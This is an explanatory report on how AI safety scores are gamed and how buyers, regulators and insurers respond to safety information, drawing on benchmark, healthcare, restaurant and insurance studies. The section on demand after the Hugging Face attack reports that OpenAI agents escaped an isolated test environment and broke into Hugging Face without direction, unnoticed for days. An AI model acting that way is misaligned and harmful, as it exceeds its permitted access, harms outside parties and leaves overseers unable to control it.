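A developer can game a test by training its model on the test's questions or, in a milder form, on similar ones. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model with different amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. With none, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a separate test with questions in the same style. When Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, it won 49.9%, so a test score can double with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the live leaderboard.

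Training for a safety test is not always gaming. A model that learns to refuse every request for help with a nerve agent is safer, even if its developer only wanted a better score. Suppose training raises a model's score from 70 to 95 on the published questions, but only to 75 on new ones of the same difficulty. Then 5 of the 25 points are a real improvement, and the other 20 come from familiarity with the test.

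### Writing policies and rewriting them

Some scores give credit for documents, and a company can write a document without changing what it does. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. But the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical limits or independent audits. xAI's framework set thresholds for dangerous abilities but had no procedure linking these thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The institute judged Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable in quality, but said Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company.

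A gap between policy and practice does not prove that a company wrote the policy to raise its score. The company may intend to follow the policy but not have finished implementing it. A written promise also gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to.

A safety promise is less useful if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their promises to pause development. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the change suggests that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have a lasting replacement.

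Some of the companies gave competition as their reason. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this is that if a careful company stops while a careless one continues, the careless one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Similarly, in the models of AI races described earlier, firms could sustain a slowdown only if each was ready to race when its rival broke the agreement.

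It is harder to tell whether a company has broken a conditional promise than an unconditional one, because someone has to decide how close its competitors are. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all supported the option of a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these proposals would take effect only if well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. The proposals did not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

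A company can easily follow a safety policy that asks little of it, so a score for compliance with its own rules would reward it for weakening them. Scoring the strength of the rules would instead penalize the company for weakening them, provided that reviewers compare each version with the previous one.

### Surgeons, nursing homes and diesel cars

Other industries have had public scores for longer, and some of their problems are well documented. In December 1990 New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see signs of illness that are not in the database. They could therefore improve their rates by turning away patients who were sicker than the data showed.

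*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states from 1987 to 1994. It measured how ill patients were by the amount of hospital care they had needed in the previous year. After the report cards began, bypass patients in the two states were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill, relative to those elsewhere. Heart attack patients, whom hospitals cannot easily select because they arrive as emergencies, showed no such fall in illness.

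Surgeons also did more bypasses. A heart attack patient's chance of having one within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, but all the extra operations went to healthier patients. Sicker patients had worse results. The share who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%. There was weaker evidence that more of them died. In an earlier survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates because of the report cards.

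Among the report cards' benefits, more of the sicker heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better able to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits, at least in the short run. Several earlier studies had found large improvements in New York, but they included only patients who had surgery, so they missed those whom surgeons turned away. An AI developer could similarly appear safer than it is by submitting only its safest models for testing.

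Nursing homes in the United States can improve their ratings by reporting better figures. The government's Medicare programme rates each home from one to five stars. Inspectors set the initial rating, and the home can then gain stars for staffing and for its residents' health. In the period that researchers studied, homes reported both measures themselves. Brookings, a think tank, notes that an average home with three stars from inspectors could reach five this way.

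Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, looked for inflated reports among 1,219 nursing homes in California from 2009 to 2013. As NIHCM's *Do Nursing Homes Inflate Their Medicare Star Ratings* (2017) explains, they first picked out homes that showed no sign of inflation and used them to predict the highest rating each of the others could plausibly get. They flagged any home whose actual rating was higher than that. By this method, 6% to 8.5% of the homes, or roughly 73 to 104, had inflated their figures, according to Chief Healthcare Executive.

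These are estimates, because the method cannot prove that any particular home lied. It may flag a home that is unusually good and miss one that exaggerates only a little. Knowingly reporting false staffing figures is fraud rather than gaming as defined here, but a reader of the star ratings cannot tell the difference.

Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions tests was a clear case of fraud. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that turned on full pollution controls only during official tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by measuring them while driving on ordinary roads. The official test took place in a laboratory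 and did not require road measurements.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Each of these methods has at least one countermeasure, but none of the countermeasures is free:

| Method of raising the score | Countermeasure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the best of many runs or versions | Report all runs, or test the chosen version again | Exposes unfinished work; takes a second test |
| Choosing the test, settings or counting rule | Register them in advance | Makes it harder to correct a badly designed test |
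| Training towards known tests | Keep the questions hidden | Outsiders cannot check the questions for mistakes |
| Writing policies without following them | Check records and decisions at random | Takes staff time and access to confidential material |
| Rewriting the policy | Keep old versions public and grade the changes | May encourage vague promises from the start |
| Choosing easier cases | Count everyone or everything at risk | Requires much more data |
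| Reporting false figures | Re-check a random sample and punish false reports | Requires inspectors and a credible penalty |

**Reporting all runs** works best when an outside body runs the tests and can count them. Arena knows how many versions a developer has submitted, but nobody outside the company knows how many it tested on its own computers. If developers had to publish every score, some might also stop testing early versions, just as a duty to publish safety results can discourage companies from looking for problems. A limit of three versions would avoid this but would not remove the gain from luck, which would fall from 7.7 points to 4.2 in the example with ten versions.

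**Advance registration** means that a developer or tester states publicly what it will measure, and how, before it starts. Researchers can still report unexpected findings. They registered hypotheses for the laboratory race game described earlier, so readers could see that its main finding came from a later analysis. A tester could also register one rule for counting cheating and still publish the results under the others. However, an AI developer can run many tests overnight, choose the one with the best result and register it the next morning. Registration is therefore much more convincing if the developer has not yet seen the questions.

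**Hidden tests** may not stay hidden for long. Singh and colleagues point out that developers who provide their models through their own service can collect every question that Chatbot Arena users send to those models. They can collect the questions in a secret safety test the same way, unless they agree not to keep them or let the tester run the model on other computers. Without such an arrangement, the tester has to keep writing new questions, which makes scores from different years harder to compare.

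**Counting everyone at risk** might have prevented some of the harm from the surgeons' report cards. California and Wisconsin published death rates for all patients with an illness, not only those who had a particular operation, so turning a patient away from surgery would not remove that patient from the figures. Dranove and colleagues found no strong evidence that surgery shifted towards healthier patients in those states. This only weakly supports the countermeasure, because the two states used less detailed data, which may have had little effect on doctors.

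**Random re-checks** deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. If inspectors check one nursing home in ten, deterring a home that would gain $100,000 from a false report takes a penalty of more than $1 million. Such checks would cover about 122 of California's 1,219 homes, including only 7 to 10 of those that had probably inflated their figures. Inspectors could find more by concentrating on suspicious homes, but homes might then learn what looks suspicious. Re-checks also limit the harm from lenient assessors, as they did in Gujarat.

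Checks under realistic conditions can be less precise than laboratory tests. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017. Traffic, weather and the measuring equipment all affect the results, so it at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road as in the laboratory. AI testers who replace a fixed set of questions with realistic tasks will also have to decide how much variation to allow before they call a model unsafe.

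## Whether buyers act on safety information

A safety score rewards careful developers only if it changes what somebody does. For it to change a purchase, five things must be true of the buyer:

- The buyer sees the score before choosing. An office manager who renews a chatbot subscription may never visit a research institute's website.
- The buyer understands it. A C+ for company practices and a 4.1% rate of reward hacking describe different things, and on some tests a lower number is better.
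- The buyer believes it, and does not assume that developers game every test.
- The buyer cares about what it measures. A score for resistance to misuse mostly describes a danger to other people.
- The buyer has an alternative, meaning a safer product that does the same job at an acceptable price.

If each of the five conditions held for 70% of buyers, independently of the others, only 0.7⁵ ≈ 17% would act on the score. The true share could be higher, because someone who cares about safety is also more likely to look for a score and learn to read it. Researchers cannot tell from sales figures alone which condition failed, but they can run an experiment that ensures some conditions hold and tests the rest.

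### A laboratory market with good and bad AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, ran the laboratory version of Akerlof's market mentioned earlier. They recruited 330 people online, and each made 30 decisions, ten on whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer alone or delegate the decision to one of ten AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten pence, and a wrong one earned nothing.

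The AI systems were simulated. Good ones were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%, while the researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. (One passage of the paper gives 15% as the bad systems' error rate, which is almost certainly a slip, because they would then have been nearly as useful as the good ones.) A new set of ten systems appeared after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and keep using it.

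Participants faced markets where three, six or nine of every ten systems were bad. Some saw only the systems' names. Others had partial disclosure, a label showing each system's measured accuracy. Every good system had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, like a product that does well on a benchmark but badly in use. Full disclosure added a second label for the quality of the system's data, which let participants identify a good system with certainty. The researchers tested full disclosure only in the market with nine bad systems in ten, with 30 people. Every other combination of market and information had 50 participants.

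Take the market with six bad systems. Without labels, a system chosen at random has a 40% chance of being good. All four good systems have a high label, and so do two of the six bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a system with a high label is good is

0.4 × 1/(0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 0.4/0.6 ≈ 67%

A person earns an average of 0.9 × 30 = 27 coins per decision with a good system, 4.5 with a bad one, and 16.5 working alone. Choosing a system at random therefore earns an average of 0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins, 3 fewer than working alone. Choosing one with a high label earns 2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 19.5, 3 more than working alone, even though a third of the systems with that label are bad.

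The same calculation for all three markets gives:

| Bad systems in ten | Chance that a random system is good | Chance that one with a high label is good | Coins gained or lost by using a random system | Coins gained or lost by using one with a high label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 70% | 88% | +3.8 | +7.7 |
| 6 | 40% | 67% | −3.0 | +3.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 25% | −9.8 | −6.4 |

The paper's table gives slightly different amounts for the first and last markets, but they lead to the same conclusion. A typical participant should always use AI when three systems are bad and never when nine are, with or without accuracy labels. The middle market is the only one where the label should change whether the participant uses AI at all.

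### What participants did

People adjusted in the right direction, but not nearly enough. The second column of this table combines the participants who saw no labels with those who saw accuracy labels:

| Bad systems in ten | Decisions handed to AI | Effect of labels on the odds of choosing a bad system | Effect of labels on earnings per task |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 60% | −91% | +36.4 coins |
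| 6 | 48% | −60% | +23.8 coins |
| 9 | 33% | −55% | +8.0 coins (not significant) |

Each task had ten decisions, so the gain of 36.4 coins is a little more than one extra correct answer per task. In the worst market, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The labels helped because people who used AI chose better systems. They had no significant effect on how often people used AI.

Without labels, participants learned little from experience. The researchers asked them several times how many of the ten systems were bad. They guessed too many when the true number was three and too few when it was six or nine, and their guesses did not improve significantly. Yet they found out after every decision whether the answer had been right, which is far more feedback than a buyer gets about a developer's security or testing.

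Full disclosure raised earnings by 91.4 coins per task compared with no disclosure, equivalent to about three more correct answers in ten. But participants handed only 57.7% of their decisions to an AI system, even though they could identify one that was right 90% of the time. On average, they earned about 147 coins less than the 810 they could have expected from always using a good system. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control or lingering distrust of AI as reasons, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

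The results suggest that simple labels work better than long reports in markets where most products are decent. Buyers need labels most in markets where most products are bad, but the results also suggest that labels help less there.

"Quality" in this experiment meant accuracy for the user, not safety for anyone else. The design also met most of the five conditions in advance. The labels were truthful and appeared on the same screen as the choice, participants earned money by using them well, and they could always answer alone. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether people could understand an imperfect signal. If a bad system had been just as accurate but easier for criminals to misuse, participants would not have earned more by choosing a good one. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect buyers to act on a label for that kind of safety.

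### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurant hygiene grades come close to meeting all five conditions outside a laboratory. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, starting in January 1998. An A required a score of at least 90 out of 100.

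In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2003), Jin and Leslie compared inspection results with the sales tax records of 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Inspectors had been scoring the restaurants for years, but before 1998 a change in score had no effect on revenue. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% for those with an A and 0.7% for those with a B, and fell by 1% for those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so getting an A instead of a B was worth roughly $13,000 in annual sales.

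This is good evidence that some buyers will act on a grade about their own health when it is posted at the door and another restaurant is nearby. The old scores had measured the same thing, so how the information reached customers evidently mattered.

Some cities in the county did not make display compulsory at first, so restaurants there could hide a bad grade. In those cities, revenue rose by 3.3% for restaurants with an A, and the results for a B or C were not reliably different. Jin and Leslie think this was because news reports had described display as compulsory, so diners who saw no card may have assumed that inspectors had not yet visited. An AI developer that publishes no test result can benefit in the same way if buyers don't know whether it has one.

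Cleaner kitchens would be a more important result than higher sales. The average inspection score rose from about 75 to 90 over the three years, and Jin and Leslie attributed a rise of about 5% to the cards. But inspectors also seem to have become more lenient. Scores formed a smooth curve before the cards but spiked sharply at exactly 90 afterwards, probably because inspectors overlooked a fault at restaurants that would otherwise have just missed an A.

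Jin and Leslie therefore looked for a benefit that inspectors could not create by rounding up scores. They reported that restaurant grade cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by about 20%. Nearly 30 places, from Seattle to South Korea, adopted restaurant grading after the study came out, and officials or commentators cited the finding in 61% of the policy debates that later researchers identified.

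Those researchers were Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They had planned to use hospital admissions to evaluate their own grading system in Seattle, but became suspicious when they calculated that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. They extended the Californian hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of reported illnesses.

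The longer records showed a large salmonella outbreak in Southern California in the years before the grades began. Hospital admissions in Los Angeles would have fallen as the outbreak faded, even without the grades. Ho and colleagues applied the original method to other Southern Californian counties that had not changed their grading and found nearly the same "effect". They also found that the original analysis had wrongly assumed that food-related and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. After they corrected this and used a better comparison group, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero.

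In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. But they accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have affected neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation, because it accounts for the fall in counties that had no new grades.

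Ho and his co-authors did not re-examine the findings about revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. The Los Angeles evidence is therefore much stronger for the claim that customers respond to a prominent grade than for the claim that the grade made them safer.

### Ratings of health plans

Choosing a health plan resembles choosing an AI provider in that it happens rarely, quality is hard to judge, and most people stay with what they have.

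A highly rated health plan may be popular for reasons that people knew without the rating. Jin and Sorensen (2005), in *Information and Consumer Choice*, found an unusual way to deal with this problem. In the late 1990s, an American non-profit collected quality data from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), a common type of plan. Each HMO could publish its rating, let the non-profit collect the data but keep it private, or refuse to take part. In 1998 about 27% published, 18% kept their data private and 55% refused, so unraveling was far from complete.

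In a simple comparison, retired federal employees seemed to respond even to private ratings, which they never saw, because plans that scored well were often already popular. Jin and Sorensen therefore treated only the extra response to published ratings as a real effect.

An estimated 99.3% of the retirees in the sample would have chosen the same plan without the ratings. Among people making a fresh choice, mostly because they had moved to another county, the ratings changed more than 8% of choices. Among those who could keep their old plan, the ratings changed less than 0.5%. New enrollees whose choice changed gained the equivalent of about $589 a year. These estimates come from a model of people's choices, not a survey.

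Other studies found similarly small effects. *Learning and the Value of Information* (2001) reports that 3.1% of employees at a large American company switched health plans when the company first gave them plan ratings, and that the ratings were worth about $10 a year per employee. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Werner and colleagues (2012) in which published grades led patients to choose better nursing homes, but the effect was "minimal".

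People also respond to the parts of a report card that they find meaningful. In 1999 and 2000, the US government sent comparisons of HMOs to 40 million people on Medicare, its insurance programme mainly for older people. Dafny and Dranove (2005), in *Do Report Cards Tell Consumers Anything They Don't Already Know?*, found that enrollees responded to customer satisfaction scores, but that other measures, such as breast cancer screening rates, did not affect which plan they chose. Enrollees also learned more about quality from other sources in the market than from the report cards.

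### What this implies for people who pay for a chatbot

Most AI subscribers probably resemble the retirees who already had a plan more than those choosing a new one. They know how to get good answers from their chatbot, it may hold months of their conversations, and they do not have to reconsider it each year. A score is more likely to reach buyers before they choose if it appears where new users compare or download products than if a research institute publishes it on a fixed date.

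The Medicare result is also a warning about scores that cover several things at once. If an AI label shows both how much users like a model and how well its developer guards against theft, many consumers may look only at the first, because it is easier to understand and describes a benefit to them.

The effect of a small response depends on what safety costs. In the earlier example, a developer sold its model for 100, and a safe model cost 70 to supply while an unsafe one cost 30. Suppose 8% of customers refuse an unsafe model because of its score, about the share of new enrollees whose choices the health ratings changed. The developer then earns 0.92 × 70 = 64.4 per potential customer from an unsafe model and 30 from a safe one, so it cuts safety. But if the safe model cost only 34, the developer would earn 66 from it and would choose it. A few attentive customers can therefore get a developer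 to fix cheap problems, such as a badly worded refusal, but not to pay for expensive work such as stronger security.

Companies may also care about a rating that customers ignore. California Healthline's *REPORT CARDS*, an article on health plans, quotes Jack Meyer, who co-wrote a study of the subject. He said that report cards did not yet significantly affect which plan employees chose, but that plans still tried to fix their weak areas because they did not want to look worse than competitors. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it fits the earlier suggestion that large AI developers mainly want to avoid ranking low on the Foundation Model Transparency Index.

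### Business customers

A company that buys AI for its staff can meet some of the five conditions much more easily than a consumer can, because one purchasing team can learn what a score means and apply it for everyone. If a bank with 10,000 employees refuses to buy any model that follows planted instructions too often in a test, only the purchasing team needs to know about the test.

Such a rule would also give developers little reason to score above the pass mark, just as a Los Angeles restaurant that raised its score from 90 to 98 still had the same A in its window. The bank would learn more by asking for detailed results on tests close to its own use.

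Businesses also have more reason than consumers to care about harms to the buyer. A law firm may lose a client if an AI agent leaks a document. Among large buyers, governments have the most reason to consider harm to others too, because they may be responsible for the victims. A ministry that chose only on price and performance would ignore that harm.

Disclosure by developers that sell mainly to businesses provides some indirect evidence. According to Stanford CRFM, the four such developers in the 2025 Transparency Index had their clearest lead on disclosing the resources used to build a model, where they averaged around five times as many points as the other nine. On the ten items about risks and safeguards discussed earlier, the same four averaged 6.0 points, about 2.6 times the others' average of 2.3.

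If business customers caused this difference, they seem to have obtained more information about how developers made their models than about how dangerous the models are. This may be because companies worry about being sued over the data in products they use. But the comparison covers only 13 developers, and it shows what they disclosed, not what customers read or did. Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell to both businesses and consumers, did better on risks and safeguards than three of the four business specialists, so selling to businesses is evidently not the only reason to publish safety information.

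Finding an alternative may be the hardest condition for a business to meet. A firm that has built software around one model must repeat its tests, rewrite its prompts and retrain its staff to switch to another. Few developers are at the frontier, and the safest may not offer the language, price or features the firm needs. Firms that design their software to work with several models can switch more easily, so a safety score is more useful to them.

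Some firms could leave a careless developer by switching to open-weight models. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that people in the industry widely consider these three to six months behind the best closed models. A firm that runs an open-weight model itself depends less on the developer's internal practices, because it controls its own security and filters. But the switch may be less safe for society, since other people can sometimes remove the model's safeguards.

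### Demand after the Hugging Face attack

An accident can reveal something about a developer that buyers have not learned from any score. In an unusually visible case, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, using a previously unknown method to break in. Perrigo notes that no OpenAI employee had directed them to do this, and that nobody at the company knew about it for several days.

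Many of the five conditions should have been easier to meet than usual. The story was in the news, readers needed no knowledge of statistics to understand it, and OpenAI itself had made the admission. If customers punish careless safety practices, one might expect some to have left.

OpenAI's reported figures show no large loss of revenue. The Business Times reported in August that the company was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $40 billion a year. On 29 September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Taken at face value, these figures imply an increase of about 75% in less than seven weeks.

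This is a weak test. OpenAI has not confirmed the higher figure, and the two reports may not have counted revenue in the same way. The company began releasing a major new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, which probably attracted customers whatever they thought of the attack. Some businesses that wanted to leave may have had to wait for their contracts to end. Nobody knows how much OpenAI would have earned without the attack. If the attack had cost it 5% of its revenue, the September figure of $70 billion would otherwise have been about $74 billion, and no outsider could have noticed the difference.

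If the figures are even roughly right, a mass departure of customers probably did not happen. But they do not show whether customers stayed because they never heard of the attack, because they heard and did not care, or because they cared but had no good alternative. The direct victim was Hugging Face, not ChatGPT users, so many customers may have seen the attack as somebody else's problem. Some may even have taken it as proof that OpenAI's models were very capable.

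The public response that Perrigo describes was mostly about policy. Within days, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for defending against cyberattacks. Many of the same companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, had just signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, and OpenAI and Google signed it later. These companies had commercial interests in the outcome, so their support for open models is not evidence that buyers had become more careful.

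Individual customer records would provide a much better test than total revenue. A researcher could compare how many OpenAI customers renewed their contracts in the months before and after the attack, and do the same for its competitors. Contracts that happened to expire just after the attack would be the most informative, because those customers had to decide whether to renew while the news was fresh.

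## How regulators and insurers use safety information

A regulator can order a developer to hand over test results that the developer's customers never see, and an insurer can refuse to cover a company that won't answer questions. Both can employ people to study what they receive, so they avoid some of the obstacles that keep buyers from acting on safety information. But an insurer cares mainly about losses it may have to pay for, and a regulator can act only within its legal authority.

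### What developers must disclose

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must comply another way.

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025. Its strictest duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York followed with the RAISE Act. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

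| Rule and its status in December 2026 | What the developer tells officials | What becomes public | Penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Technical documents on request; serious incidents | A summary of the training data | Up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Full safety framework; a risk report on each covered model | Summaries, where they help to assess or reduce systemic risk | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |
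| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from models in use inside the company | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (takes effect in January 2027) | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
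| White House accord (voluntary) | Nothing that a court can enforce | Nothing that a court can enforce | None under the accord |

These rules require developers to disclose some safety information but largely let them decide what to promise. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices into its framework, according to the bill summary on CalMatters. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, adds that the developer must update the framework every year. A developer could meet both requirements with a framework that commits it to little.

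The White House accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported when the companies signed it. A company that lied about these might break ordinary laws against misleading customers or investors, but it would face no penalty for breaking the accord itself.

### What a false statement costs

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a prosecutor cannot win a case just by showing that a reassuring claim turned out to be wrong.

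The maximum penalty is far higher in Europe than in California. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI earns about every 13 minutes at its reported August 2026 revenue of more than $40 billion a year. Europe's maximum is 3% of revenue, which for OpenAI would be $1.2 billion. If officials had a one-in-ten chance of discovering a false statement, the expected penalty would be at most $100,000 in California and $120 million in Europe.

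Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that California's limit on penalties under SB 53 applies even to incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Victims can still bring ordinary lawsuits, and a large developer has much more reason to fear those lawsuits, or a scandal, than the penalty.

There is little public record so far of regulators using safety disclosures to punish a developer. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, made one early attempt to hold a company to its published promises. In February 2026 it compared OpenAI's safety framework with the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex and alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the safeguards were necessary only if a model with such strong hacking skills could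 also work on its own for long periods.

The Midas Project could make its allegation only because both documents were public. If OpenAI had sent them to the state in confidence, only officials could have noticed the apparent mismatch. The allegation is not a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

### Public or confidential reports

Under California's SB 53, the state's public-records law does not apply to reports of critical safety incidents, assessments of risks from internal use, or reports from employees, according to the bill's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. Officials can share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security.

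A developer can tell officials in confidence things that it could not safely publish, such as the exact method an attacker used to defeat its safeguards. But far fewer people can then look for mistakes in what it reports. Suppose a report contains an error that any one expert has a 5% chance of noticing, and that experts work independently. The chance that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% with three government experts, and 99% with 100 outside experts who have the same report.

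The advantage of publication shrinks if the public version leaves out most of the useful detail. If each outsider has a 0.1% chance of noticing the error, at least one of 100 will notice it about 10% of the time, slightly less often than the three officials would. Publishing a heavily cut report is therefore a poor substitute for giving the full one to somebody competent.

Officials may lack the expertise to judge what developers tell them. In California, developers' reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. It will need specialists to tell a minor malfunction from an early sign of something worse. Officials who depend on developers for explanations may also come to share the developers' views, and the public would have little chance to notice.

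A government can combine public and confidential reporting. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the original for five years. Readers therefore know that something is missing, and an investigator can later check whether the company had a good reason to remove it.

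### California's rules for auditors

In September 2026 California also adopted two laws about the people who check AI systems. One of them, SB 813, was approved on 9 September (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), and most Californian laws take effect the following January. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it the first framework of its kind in the country (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

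California's SB 813 concerns "independent verification organisations". Under an earlier version of the bill, a state agency would have given this status to auditors with demonstrated expertise, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Audits could check whether an AI system complied with state law or assess it against an advanced safety standard. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

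A register could be useful because anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, by some estimates more than 500 firms in the United Kingdom sell AI assurance, and few if any hold certificates from the national accreditation service.

Registration alone would not stop developers from hiring the most lenient auditor on the list. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors", like the American body that oversees accounting firms, that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. An auditor would then risk all its business, not just one contract, by approving a bad report.

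### What a safety score is worth to an insurer

An insurer has a more direct reason than a regulator to distinguish safe developers from risky ones, because it loses money if it charges them the wrong price. Suppose half of developers are safe, with expected losses of $1 million a year, and half are risky, with expected losses of $5 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge each developer $3 million a year to break even, before its own expenses.

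Developers may pay somewhat more than their expected losses to avoid an unpredictable bill. Suppose a safe developer will pay up to $2 million for insurance and a risky one up to $6 million. If the insurer charges everyone $3 million, the safe developers leave, and it must charge the remaining risky ones $5 million. This is Akerlof's lemons problem with the roles reversed, because the customer, not the seller, knows the quality.

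Now suppose the insurer has a safety score that is right 80% of the time for both kinds of developer. Of those with a good score, 80% are safe, so if everyone buys cover, the break-even premium for them is

0.8 × $1 million + 0.2 × $5 million = $1.8 million

The premium for developers with a bad score is 0.2 × $1 million + 0.8 × $5 million = $4.2 million. Safe developers with a good score will buy cover at $1.8 million. The fifth of safe developers with a bad score will still leave, which raises the premium for everyone else with a bad score to $5 million. An imperfect score therefore brings four-fifths of the safe developers back into the market.

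The score also rewards a developer for becoming safer. If everyone has to buy cover, a safe developer pays 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 4.2 = $2.28 million on average and a risky one pays $3.72 million, a difference of $1.44 million a year. For a score that is right with probability *p*, the difference is (2*p* − 1)² × $4 million:

| How often the score is right | Premium with a good score | Premium with a bad score | Average yearly saving from being safe |
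|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% (no better than chance) | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $0 |
| 60% | $2.6 million | $3.4 million | $0.16 million |
| 80% | $1.8 million | $4.2 million | $1.44 million |
| 90% | $1.4 million | $4.6 million | $2.56 million |
| 100% | $1.0 million | $5.0 million | $4.0 million |

A slightly informative score has almost no effect on incentives. At 60% accuracy, the saving is only 4% of the $4 million difference in expected losses.

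Even at 80%, insurance may leave developers with less reason to be careful than they had without it. An uninsured developer that pays for all its accidents saves $4 million by being safe, while an insured one saves only $1.44 million because the insurer pays for the accidents. This is moral hazard, and insurers usually reduce it by making customers pay part of each loss. If the developer paid a quarter of every loss and the premium fell by a quarter, the saving would be 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 1.44 = $2.08 million.

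Insurance therefore improves the incentive only if the developer would have escaped most of the cost without it, for example by going bankrupt. If an uninsured developer would have borne only $500,000 of the $4 million difference, a saving of $1.44 million is a much stronger incentive.

Gaming the score can undo this. Suppose half of the risky developers learn to get a good score, and a fifth of the other half get one by luck. Then 60% of risky developers have a good score, and only 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57% of all developers with a good score are safe. The premium for that group rises to about $2.7 million, and the safe developers leave again.

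### Few claims and changing models

Insurers normally find out who is risky by counting claims, which could be slow for AI. Suppose the losses in the example come from rare accidents costing $100 million each, and that each year a safe developer has a 1% chance of one and a risky developer has a 5% chance. The chance of going ten years without an accident is then about 90% for a safe developer and 60% for a risky one. An insurer that began with even odds should be only 60% confident that a developer with a clean ten-year record is safe. It would learn more in a day from the 80% score.

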